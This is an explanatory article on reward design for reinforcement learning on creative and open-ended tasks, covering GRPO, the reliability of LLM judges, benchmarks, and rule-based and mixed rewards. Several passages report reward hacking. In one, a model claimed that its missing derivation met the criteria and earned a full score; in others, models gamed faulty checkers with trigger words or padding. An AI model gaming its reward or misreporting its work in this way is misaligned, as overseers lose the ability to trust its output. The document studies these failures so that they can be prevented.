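# Designing rewards for AI systems that cannot reliably judge their own creative and open-ended work

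## Training on a score when the work has no answer key

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the *policy*) produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number (the *reward*), and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to imitate text, to make the model better at particular kinds of work.

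In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an answer key or a test, which checks that the final answer matches or the program runs correctly. Stories, advice, essays and research ideas have neither. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives medical consultation and creative writing as examples of tasks where evaluation is subjective and no correct answer exists. The usual substitute is a *judge*, a language model that reads the output and scores it. The judge can be the policy itself. But judges make mistakes, and models often misjudge their own writing, so the designer has to build a reward from judgements that are only partly reliable, then optimise the policy against it for hundreds or thousands of steps.

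An invented example makes the problem concrete. A prompt asks for a story of at most 300 words about a lighthouse keeper, and the policy writes three drafts:

| Draft | Description | Words | True quality (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tidy and conventional | 280 | 5 |
| B | Striking | 340 | 8 |
| C | Conventional, ends with a note praising itself | 290 | 4 |

The drafts and figures are made up. "True quality" means the judgment of an ideal reader, which is not available in any real training run. Draft B is the best story of the three and the only one that breaks the instruction.

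### From scores to updates

One pass through the training loop goes like this:

1. The training program takes a prompt from its collection.
2. The policy writes several outputs for that prompt. Chance enters into each choice of word, so the outputs differ.
3. A rule or a judge gives each output a score.
4. The program adjusts the policy's internal weights, so that the better-scoring outputs become more probable and the worse-scoring ones less.

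The training loop then repeats with the updated policy. The outputs at step 500 come from a different policy than those at step 1, so a judge that scored the early outputs accurately may be unreliable on the later ones.

The most common recipe for the last step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a score to expect. GRPO drops that second model and takes the average score of the group as its yardstick. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of output $i$ is

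$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The update makes an output with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable. (Two brakes limit each step: a cap on how much any one change in probability can count, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy.) *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question; three are enough to see the arithmetic. If a perfect judge scored the lighthouse drafts 5, 8 and 4, the mean would be 5.67 and the standard deviation 1.70, and the advantages would come out at −0.39 for A, +1.37 for B and −0.98 for C. Training would push the policy towards B, away from C, and mildly away from A.

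Now suppose the judge adds two points to every score. The scores become 7, 10 and 6, the mean also rises by two, and the advantages stay the same. The policy therefore learns only from differences within a group. A score of 8, for example, gets a negative advantage if every other output in the group scores 9. If every output gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that such groups are common even when the scoring is correct.

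Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small scoring errors into large advantages. The division is harmless when a judge uses a narrow range but gets the order and proportions right. Scores of 7.5, 7.8 and 7.4 for the three drafts produce exactly the same advantages as the perfect judge's scores. But if three drafts are equally good and the judge's scores vary by a tenth of a point, giving 5.0, 5.1 and 5.0, the draft that scored 5.1 gets an advantage of +1.41. That is slightly more than Draft B got for being three points better than the next-best draft. Some versions of the method set a minimum value for the divisor, as *OR Else* (2026) does, and one variant that Gupta and Joshi describe omits the division.

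A reward can also rank outputs correctly and still lead to slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward's accuracy as the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, and prove that accuracy is not enough. If the reward barely separates the outputs the policy is likely to write, training is slow, and a less accurate reward with a wider spread can do better. Their lower bound on the time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. The proof covers the plain objective, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division widens a narrow spread, but it amplifies the judge's errors along with the real differences.

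In GRPO's basic form, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a draft receives the whole draft's advantage. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPD Before RL* that a score assigned after the complete response does not identify which decisions led to it. If Draft C scores well, training reinforces both the lighthouse story and the self-praise. Training separates the two only over many groups, as it more consistently reinforces whichever feature appears more regularly with high scores.

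### Noise, bias and blind spots

"The judge is unreliable" can mean at least three things, which affect training very differently. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the main distinction, between random and systematic errors. An error is random if it does not depend on the prompt or the output once the true reward is fixed. A systematic error does depend on them, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

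Random noise is the mildest of the three. A noisy judge might give Draft B an 8 on one reading and a 5 on the next, for no reason to be found in the draft. Over many groups the errors mostly cancel. For scores that are simply pass or fail, Gupta and Joshi's survey gives a compact account: if the scorer wrongly passes a share $\rho^+$ of bad outputs and wrongly fails a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

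$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is the share of good work a scorer passes minus the share of bad work it passes. In theory, a model learns more slowly when $J$ is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative. A scorer that fails 30% of good work and passes 20% of bad work has a $J$ of 0.5, which leaves half the signal.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python problems, where unit tests supply a nearly faultless reward that can be corrupted on purpose. They inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen share of groups. With 20% of groups inverted, an 8-billion-parameter model ended within one percentage point of its score under clean training, and with 30% inverted within about two, though the confidence intervals leave room for larger losses. Inverting whole groups did less harm than inverting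 individual outputs. When the inversions hit individual outputs, so that a group contained both true and false scores, even a 10% rate lowered the score at the best checkpoint by about 3.6 points. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though $J$ was then 0.4, well above zero.

A steady bias shifts scores in the same direction every time. If it shifts every draft's score equally, it cancels out, as with the generous judge. A bias is harmful when it depends on some ordinary feature of the work. For example, a judge might mark down unconventional stories. If it takes two points off Draft B, the scores are 5, 6 and 4, and B still wins. If it takes four off, the scores are 5, 4 and 4, and the policy learns to write like Draft A. So the bias does harm when it is larger than the real differences between drafts in the group, which may happen often in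 creative work. Taking more samples does not help, because they all contain the same error.

A blind spot is a systematic error in the policy's favour that training can find. It may be hard to notice at first because few early outputs trigger it. Suppose the judge adds five points to any story that ends by praising itself. Draft C now scores 9 against 8 for B and 5 for A, its advantage is +0.98, and the next batch of drafts will contain more self-praise. If self-praise always adds exactly five points, the bonus cancels once every draft includes it, and advantages depend on the story again, though the self-praise remains. If self-praise earns full marks, every draft that includes it scores 10, so once they all do, all advantages are zero and learning stops. If self-praise crowds out the story, the work gets worse while the score goes up.

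Egashira and colleagues produced versions of all this on purpose. They trained two small models on arithmetic with a correct answer-checker, into which they had built particular faults:

- Random flips delayed learning and did little to the final result.
- A checker that also accepted near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50 almost every wrong answer was passing, which left nothing to learn from.
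- A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" also produced a plateau, at 64.3% of problems solved in Gupta and Joshi's account, against 85.6% under the faultless checker. The models wrote mostly sound arithmetic with "Certainly" in front.
- A checker that accepted anything containing "python" brought the figure down to 0.6%. The models wrote imitation code and then an arbitrary number.

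To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, they calculated each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average *true* advantage of the outputs that contain it. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before they did harm. In the lighthouse group, the self-praising note has a conditional advantage of −0.98 and appears in one of the three drafts, so it is both common and negative, the combination that led to collapse. However, three invented drafts are very little evidence.

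The direction of the error matters too, because wrongly accepting bad work teaches the model to repeat it, whereas wrongly rejecting good work means the model misses a chance to learn from it. When the checker rejected every answer in English, nearly all correct answers failed at the start, yet training recovered. One model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated English words that threw off the language detector.

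Checking the judge before training can miss the danger. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The initial error rate fell but the outcome got worse, apparently because the remaining errors all pushed the model in one direction. Plesner and colleagues state that their reassuring results on noise do not cover persistent blind spots. Arithmetic with planted faults is very different from fiction, but blind spots also occur naturally. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run against a model judge in which 94% of outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

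A bias and a blind spot differ in degree. A preference for conventional prose becomes a blind spot if the policy can satisfy it with prose so conventional that no reader would want it.

### Whose judgement is unreliable

In *self-judging*, the policy or a copy of it scores the policy's own outputs. Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy from before training. They reason that language models are often better at telling good work from bad than at producing it. But the writer and the judge may have the same weaknesses. For example, a model that tends to end a story with a note of self-praise is unlikely to mark the story down for it.

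An outside judge is a separate model, so its errors need not match the policy's habits. Those errors also depend partly on budget. Wang and colleagues chose a 32-billion-parameter judge for practical deployment and training speed, and they accept that a more capable one might give better rewards. A designer can replace an inadequate outside judge with a better one, whereas replacing the judge in a self-judging system means giving up self-judging. The designer can also use a stronger *reference judge* to check the training without supplying the reward.

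Disagreement among people is a separate problem that even the best judge cannot remove. The mathematics in Razin and colleagues' paper assumes one "ground truth" reward that the judge approximates well or badly. But two careful readers can differ over Draft B without either making a mistake, in which case there is no single number to approximate. In training, this disagreement looks like one of the other errors. If each score comes from a reader picked at random, it looks like noise around the average taste. If all the scores come from one group of readers, everyone else will experience the result as a steady bias. Somebody has to decide whose verdict counts, and the fixed quality figures for the three drafts depend on that decision having already been made.

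### Reward hacking and the three designs

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what the designer meant it to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which performance on the true objective must fall. The broader definition also covers cases where scores rise but the work stays the same. A designer who sees only the scores can't distinguish these cases from ones where the work gets worse.

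Something similar to Draft C happened in a real training run. Wang and colleagues trained a model on science questions, with a judge marking its answers against written criteria. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. After 600 training steps, the model replied with a description of a derivation and added that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, that the argument was factual and that the response met the criteria. The judge gave it the full score of 1.000. A model prepared differently wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648. Similar suspicious phrases appeared in 75% of the first model's test answers. When the researchers had the same judge regrade those answers, with an instruction to give no credit for bare claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could therefore detect the missing content, at least much of the time, but had not done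 so under its ordinary instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which models wrote long self-evaluations that got past the judge.

Designers have three main ways to specify the reward. A *rule reward* comes from a fixed test, such as a word limit or a unit test, so people do all the judging in advance, when they choose the test. A *judged reward* is a judge's overall verdict on a particular output, so all the judging happens when that output is scored. A *criteria reward* uses a *rubric*, a list of written criteria with weights, usually made for one prompt. A judge marks each criterion met or not met, and the weights of those met add up to the score. This splits the judging between writing the rubric and scoring the output, and errors can enter at either stage. The rubric may leave out what makes a story good,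 or the judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't.

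## How well models judge creative and open-ended work

Judged rewards and criteria rewards both depend on a model that can recognise good work. Researchers usually test this ability before training by giving the judge texts that people have already rated and counting how often its verdicts match the human ratings. These tests are easier for the judge than training is, because no policy has yet learned to exploit its weaknesses.

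Most of the tests show the judge two texts and ask it to pick one. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the text that people preferred, so random guessing scores 50%. If the judge's errors are random, the fraction of the signal left for training is the share of right picks minus the share of wrong ones, much like $J$ for pass-or-fail scores. A judge with 54% accuracy keeps 8% of the signal, and a judge with 73% keeps 46%. Systematic errors do more harm than random ones at the same accuracy.

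### The limit set by human disagreement

When readers disagree, no judge can agree with all of them, so an accuracy of 68% may be poor on one task and close to the highest possible on another.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to turn research ideas into experiments and written reports, then had GPT-5.5 choose the better report in each pair. To check its choices, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair using the same criteria as GPT-5.5, and five people saw each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts who saw the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time.

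It may seem odd that a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree among themselves. A simple model explains it. Suppose that each pair has a verdict that most experts would reach, and that each expert independently reaches it with probability $p$. Two experts agree if they both reach it or both miss it, so

$$P(\text{two experts agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.58 gives $p = 0.7$. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would then agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, and no judge could do better. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 was almost as good as a judge could be.

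However, the model treats every pair as equally hard, and the experiment used only ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The result suggests that GPT-5.5 was about as reliable as a typical expert, but does not show that it was better.

A finished report also gives a judge more to check than a bare idea does. When Artiles and colleagues compared ideas from four sources, people gave Gemini's ideas the lowest average rating, while GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, ranked them second. This is weak evidence that people and the model disagree, because people rated overall quality while GPT-5.5 looked for ideas that were plausible but unlikely to occur to researchers. People also saw only ten ideas from each source.

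### Choosing between two pieces of writing

Test designers can raise the human limit by keeping only the pairs on which readers agree. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Correctness* with 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious faults in grammar, fact or relevance to the prompt. Eleven trained annotators shared the scoring, on a scale from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and publishable). A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

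The researchers then tested 21 judges of three types. An *untrained judge* here means a general-purpose language model with no special training in judging.

| Type of judge | How it reaches a verdict | Models | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Gives each text a single number | 4 | 52.7% |
| Untrained judge | Reads both texts and picks one | 14 | 53.9% |
| Generative reward model | Writes out its reasoning, then picks one | 3 | about 65% |

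The paper's main figure for generative reward models, 81.8%, is one model's score on the English pairs. The 65% in the table is the average over all three models and both languages. Among the untrained judges, Doubao-1.5-Pro had the best English score, 68.7%. OpenAI's o3, a model built for lengthy reasoning, scored 48.1%.

The low scores are striking because the annotators mostly agreed about these pairs. But there are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. One of the four scalar models specializes in mathematics. Two have identical published scores in seven of the eight English genres, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that always picked the longer text might well have beaten chance, so part of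 the 81.8% could come from length.

Judges do much better on *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a test built from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. In each of its 2,480 pairs, the preferred story is the one with more upvotes. The test excludes stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The more popular story in each pair is also the newer one, so it didn't win by being visible for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained for the task, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71%, GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and small open models scored below 60%.

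Training on the forum's preferences helped. Fein and colleagues used another 43,827 pairs to train reward models, and the best reached 78%. One kind used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It gives story $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that readers prefer it to story $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives higher scores to the stories people preferred. The model therefore predicts one forum's taste, and upvotes also depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation.

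The 78% did not carry over well to machine-written text. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their trained reward model to select the best and worst. When 46 online workers compared the two, they preferred the one the model had rated best only 56.4% of the time. On five other writing tests, which consist largely of machine-written and edited text, the reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. Human disagreement may account for some of this, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart.

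Much of the gap between the two benchmarks may therefore arise because one uses machine-written texts. Amateur stories vary widely in quality, and a judge can score well by noticing the weak ones. *Beyond Correctness* uses only texts from capable models, and a filter had removed the obvious failures. A policy in training produces texts much more like these, so the scores in the fifties are probably a better guide to the judge's reliability as a reward than the scores in the seventies. This explanation is tentative because the benchmarks also differ in genre, language and source of ratings.

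The two studies seem to disagree about written reasoning. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model's score fell from 78% to 72% when it was trained to explain itself before choosing. They suggest that reasoning in words adds noise to judgments of taste. But the model learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% on the test, so those explanations may be at fault. In *Beyond Correctness*, two generative reward models of the same size both wrote out their reasoning but scored 81.8% and 56.8% on the English pairs, so how a judge was trained evidently matters more than whether it reasons in words.

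### Which qualities judges recognise

Judges are most reliable when they have something definite to look for in the text. Ying and colleagues report that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that focuses on safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. Checking for these is close to checking whether a story meets its constraints, such as mentioning a lighthouse keeper and staying within 300 words, but RewardBench doesn't test whether the story is good.

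*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) separates creativity into eleven qualities. In the study, 115 people rated 200 short stories on five-point scales, giving 441 sets of ratings in total. Half the stories were written by people and half by language models. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the same stories on the same scales, with a separate request for each quality so that one score would not influence the next.

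The researchers compared the judge's and the readers' rankings of the human-written stories using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of story pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration (richness of detail). If there were no ties, the judge and the readers would have put about 66% of pairs in the same order. Tau was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The values for novelty, effectiveness and usefulness were also too small to distinguish from zero.

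Some of this weakness comes from the human ratings. Each story received only about two, so one unusual reader could change its average a lot. All but ten of the participants were native Italian speakers, and the researchers offered them Italian machine translations of the stories, which may have blurred the original style. These problems affect every quality, so they can't explain why elaboration did better than surprise unless people also disagree more about surprise, which is quite possible. The result for usefulness is less informative because usefulness was meant to capture how well a story answers its prompt, and the judge's instructions had no place for the prompt.

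Of the eleven qualities, elaboration is the closest to coverage, meaning whether a text includes what it should, but even on elaboration the agreement was modest. A judge may do better with a precise question, such as whether an answer contains a derivation. The judge in the statistical-physics example did better once its instructions ruled out bare claims.

Synthesis is harder to judge, since the value of a research idea depends on how it combines what is already known. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They grouped the papers by the reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so that acceptance would depend mainly on the ideas. The judge gave the two sets almost the same average score, 2.84 and 2.85. When they turned its scores into yes-or-no verdicts,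 54% were correct. GPT-4o's scores for the papers' contribution had the highest correlation with the reviewers, 0.234, where 1 is perfect.

The same study's scores for creative writing suggest that judges do better than its reported accuracy of 51% implies. Lu and colleagues used 150 plots by people, which they labelled creative, and 150 by language models, which they labelled uncreative. They counted a plot as judged creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all by people, which produced the 51% figure. Yet the average scores were 2.69 for people's plots and 2.02 for the models', and given the spread of the scores, a random human plot would outscore a random machine plot roughly three times in four. The strict cut-off discarded this information, but GRPO would keep it, since a judge's general severity cancels out.

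The labels are also imperfect. When six graduate students compared random pairs from the study's datasets, their choices matched the labels only 73% of the time. A judge could also have told the plots apart by recognising machine writing, without judging which was more creative.

Telling a judge to value surprise does not reliably bring its verdicts closer to people's. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas from 678 people who work in marketing and advertising, then ranked 16 language models by these votes and again by the votes of three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each judge worked under three sets of instructions, one of which explicitly rewarded surprising and unconventional ideas. When the task was to propose wild ideas, where surprise should matter most, no judge agreed with people more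 closely under the surprise instructions than under either of the other sets. GPT-4o's correlation with people, for example, was 0.41 under the surprise instructions and 0.57 under a set that balanced creativity with craft.

The study reports 27 Spearman correlations across all judges, instructions and kinds of task. These correlations compare two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. They range from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 of them are 0.35 or less. Bhat and colleagues conclude that automated judges cannot replace human ones. However, people hardly separated the models. The gap between the top and bottom models was 0.45 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the best would beat the worst only 61% of the time. Even a second panel of marketers might have ranked them differently. The study also compares rankings of whole models, whereas a reward has to compare individual drafts. Bhat and colleagues work for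 Springboards.ai, a commercial vendor in this field.

### What judges mistake for quality

A judge that agrees with people half the time may be choosing at random, or it may be favoring a feature that people care less about. The second case is worse for training because a policy can learn to produce that feature.

Length is the best-known example. In the Reddit data, the longer story was more popular in 65% of pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. For comparison, they also trained a small reward model without this step. It learned to use length as a shortcut, choosing the longer story much more often than readers had, and its accuracy on the balanced test reached only 70%.

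Detail has a similar effect. In the story study, Tutone and colleagues found that human readers' creativity scores were most strongly linked to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity scores were most strongly linked to elaboration and had no link to surprise. Training a policy on those scores would encourage it to add description but do little to encourage plot twists.

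Structure and tone also affect judgments. In the marketing study, the judges often ranked o3 near the top, while people ranked it in the middle. Bhat and colleagues link this to the judges' preference for one clear idea, a simple structure and a confident tone. People can find structure and technical vocabulary tiresome. The annotators' scoring guide for *Beyond Correctness* penalized texts with a subheading on every paragraph, or with misplaced jargon, such as "quantum" in a piece unrelated to science. A judge that mistook either feature for sophistication would choose the wrong text, but the published accuracies do not show how often this happened.

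The story study also allows a direct comparison of how people and a judge respond to machine writing when neither knows who wrote the stories.

| Quality (1 to 5) | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
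| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge rated the machine stories 0.70 points higher than the human stories for novelty. People rated them only 0.15 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For surprise, people slightly favoured the human stories, while the judge favoured the machine ones. The difference in overall creativity was about 0.1 points for both the judge and people, partly because the judge's scores had almost no room to rise.

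Llama seems to favour machine-written style in general. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, which came from five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Not all judges share this preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge in the study by Lu and colleagues, gave higher scores to the plots that people had written.

The judge gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality, value, fluency, effectiveness and elaboration. This is perhaps the most serious problem for training, because a policy learns nothing from drafts with identical scores. A judge like this would be useless as a reward for creativity, even if its preference for machine writing did no harm. Asking it to compare drafts directly, or to use a finer scale, might recover some differences.

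### The age of the judges

Most of these results come from models that are old as of October 2026. Tutone and colleagues' August 2026 study used Llama-3.3-70B, released in December 2024, because it was open and affordable, and they warn that other judges may behave differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest judge on *LitBench*, came out in February 2025. The marketing study used models from late 2024 to May 2025, and the newest judges in *Beyond Correctness* are from the 2025 generation of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

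GPT-5.5, the only judge from 2026 in this group, has the best result relative to human agreement. This is only weak evidence that judges are improving, because it was judging research reports, and only ten pairs of them. The older results don't show a steady trend. Larger models generally did better on *LitBench*, but in *Beyond Correctness* o3 scored below the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

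As policies improve, they make fewer of the plain mistakes that judges detect well, so the remaining differences between drafts are more often matters of originality or taste. A new judge may therefore score higher on an old benchmark and still struggle to rank drafts from a policy of its own generation.

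## The case for rewarding only what a fixed rule can check

If judges are unreliable and training exploits their mistakes, one response is to reward only what a fixed test can check, even if the test covers a small part of what makes the work good. The argument is that a crude but fixed test is better than a subtle one that the policy can learn to fool. A word counter, for example, can't tell whether a story is moving, but nothing in the story can make it count 340 words as 300. It also gives the same result at step 5,000 of training as at step 1, and anyone can read its code to see what it rewards.

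Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They developed it mainly for mathematics and code. The question here is how much of it carries over to work without an answer key.

### DeepSeek's reason for avoiding learned judges

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known statement of the argument in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on training a model to reason. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

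DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. In one example from the report, the scores from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests.

However, for the full R1 model, DeepSeek used rule rewards for reasoning and reward models for general requests. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400, because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. In its report, DeepSeek names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, it trained on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds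 of steps.

So DeepSeek's experience supports limiting how long a policy trains against a judge, but it doesn't show that rewards should come only from rules. The short exposure may even have been worthwhile, since R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during that last stage, while most mathematics scores changed little. But a GPT-4 model judged that test, so part of the gain could come from R1 learning to write answers that judge models score highly.

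Later designers have generally not relied on fixed rules alone. The science-question run that produced the fake derivation used a judge for 600 steps, and two systems described below, RLMR and Qwen-AgentWorld, keep a judge throughout and use checks to limit it.

### What a rule can check in open-ended work

Fixed rules can check more than the length of a piece of writing. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. This stopped the model from mixing English and Chinese but slightly reduced its coding performance. DeepSeek also searched its training data for runs of ten tokens that matched test questions. The same kind of search could find copied text in an essay, though DeepSeek acknowledges that the method misses paraphrases.

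| Feature | Fixed test | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count the words | Padding up to the limit |
| Format | Look for the required parts | Sections with nothing useful in them |
| Banned words | Search for them | A clumsy synonym |
| Required elements | Search for a word or sentence | A lighthouse keeper mentioned once and forgotten |
| Citations | Check that each reference resolves to a real source | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
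| Copied text | Search for long matching passages | A close paraphrase |

No such test can check whether an ending follows from the story, whether advice suits the person who asked for it, or whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

If the word limit is the whole reward, lighthouse drafts A and C score 1, and Draft B, which is over the limit, scores 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the advantages are +0.71 for A, −1.41 for B and +0.71 for C. Training therefore makes B, the best story, less likely, and it reinforces A and C equally, even though only one of them praises itself.

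A defender of rules can reasonably reply that the word counter does not favour self-praise either, so over many groups the habit should neither spread nor disappear, unless it happens to go with shorter stories. Once every draft is within the limit, training stops changing the policy, whereas a judge with a blind spot would keep changing it. On this account, rules fail because the model learns too little from them, rather than learning the wrong thing as it does when a judge fails.

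That answer holds only if length is unrelated to quality. If the striking stories tend to be long, a word limit discourages them, or at least this policy's way of writing them. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this kind of damage when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model only on whether its writing met the prompt's constraints. Its score on WritingBench, a writing test, fell from 6.14 to 5.73.

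### Using rules to limit a judge

A more modest version of the view keeps the judge for quality and uses rules to restrict what it can reward. Liao and colleagues illustrate why with an advertising slogan that had to start with X and have no more than 15 words. Their writing judge gave 8.9 to a slogan that complied and 9.0 to one that began with "eXperience" and ran to 16 words.

The obvious remedy is to average the writing score with a pass-or-fail score for the constraints. But an average with fixed weights gives no guarantee. If most drafts in a group break the rules, the best-written of them may still beat the group's mean, and training will reinforce it. RLMR (reinforcement learning with mixed rewards) instead sets the penalty separately for each group:

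1. A reward model trained on 200,000 comparisons scores the writing in each draft.
2. A checker decides whether each draft meets all the prompt's constraints. Missing one counts as failing.
3. The program calculates a penalty $\delta$ and subtracts it from the score of every failing draft.
4. GRPO computes the advantages from the adjusted scores.

The third step is slightly tricky because subtracting points from some drafts also lowers the group's mean. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ drafts fail, and the best-written failing draft has a score of $r_{\max}$. That draft has to end up at least a margin $\gamma$ below the new mean:

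$$r_{\max} - \delta \le \frac{\sum r_i - k\delta}{n} - \gamma$$

Solving for the penalty gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum r_i}{n-k}$$

If the best failing draft scores below the mean, every failing draft does, so they all get a negative advantage. In the paper's example, three drafts score 8, 8 and 3, the second fails, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, which changes the scores to 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. The failing draft still ranks above the weak draft that obeyed the rules, but training now discourages both. When every draft fails, $n-k$ is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the method discards those groups. It also discards groups whose scores are all very high or all very low.

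If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the value Liao and colleagues generally use, and the judge is perfect, the penalty for Draft B is 4.25. The advantages become +1.39 for A, −0.93 for B and −0.46 for C. B still ranks last, but C no longer does as well as A because the judge can tell them apart.

Now suppose the judge has the blind spot for self-praise and scores the drafts 5, 8 and 9. The penalty on B is 1.75, which raises C's advantage to +1.35, from +0.98 without any rule. Because a rule can correct a judge's scores only for drafts that break it, the word limit lowers the score of C's closest competitor and leaves C's score unchanged, which makes the judge's mistake more harmful.

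Here are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | WritingBench (writing) | WriteEval (writing, % wins) | ComplexBench (instructions, %) | IFEval (instructions, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.93 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing judge only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraint checker only | 5.73 | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
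| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Using the writing judge alone made the model worse at following instructions, and average length grew to over 1,400 tokens. RLMR did better than the fixed average on all four tests, but part of that improvement comes from discarding uninformative groups. Without that filter, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only 0.21 more than the fixed average, and 9.31% on WriteEval.

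Claude models graded both writing tests, so the human evaluation matters more. On 200 prompts from WriteEval, annotators preferred RLMR to the judge-only model 45.5% of the time and to the fixed average 33.5% of the time. They could also call a tie, so RLMR didn't necessarily lose the rest, but in about two thirds of the comparisons with the fixed average, they did not prefer the more elaborate method. The abstract's win rate of 72.75% is much higher and may treat ties differently.

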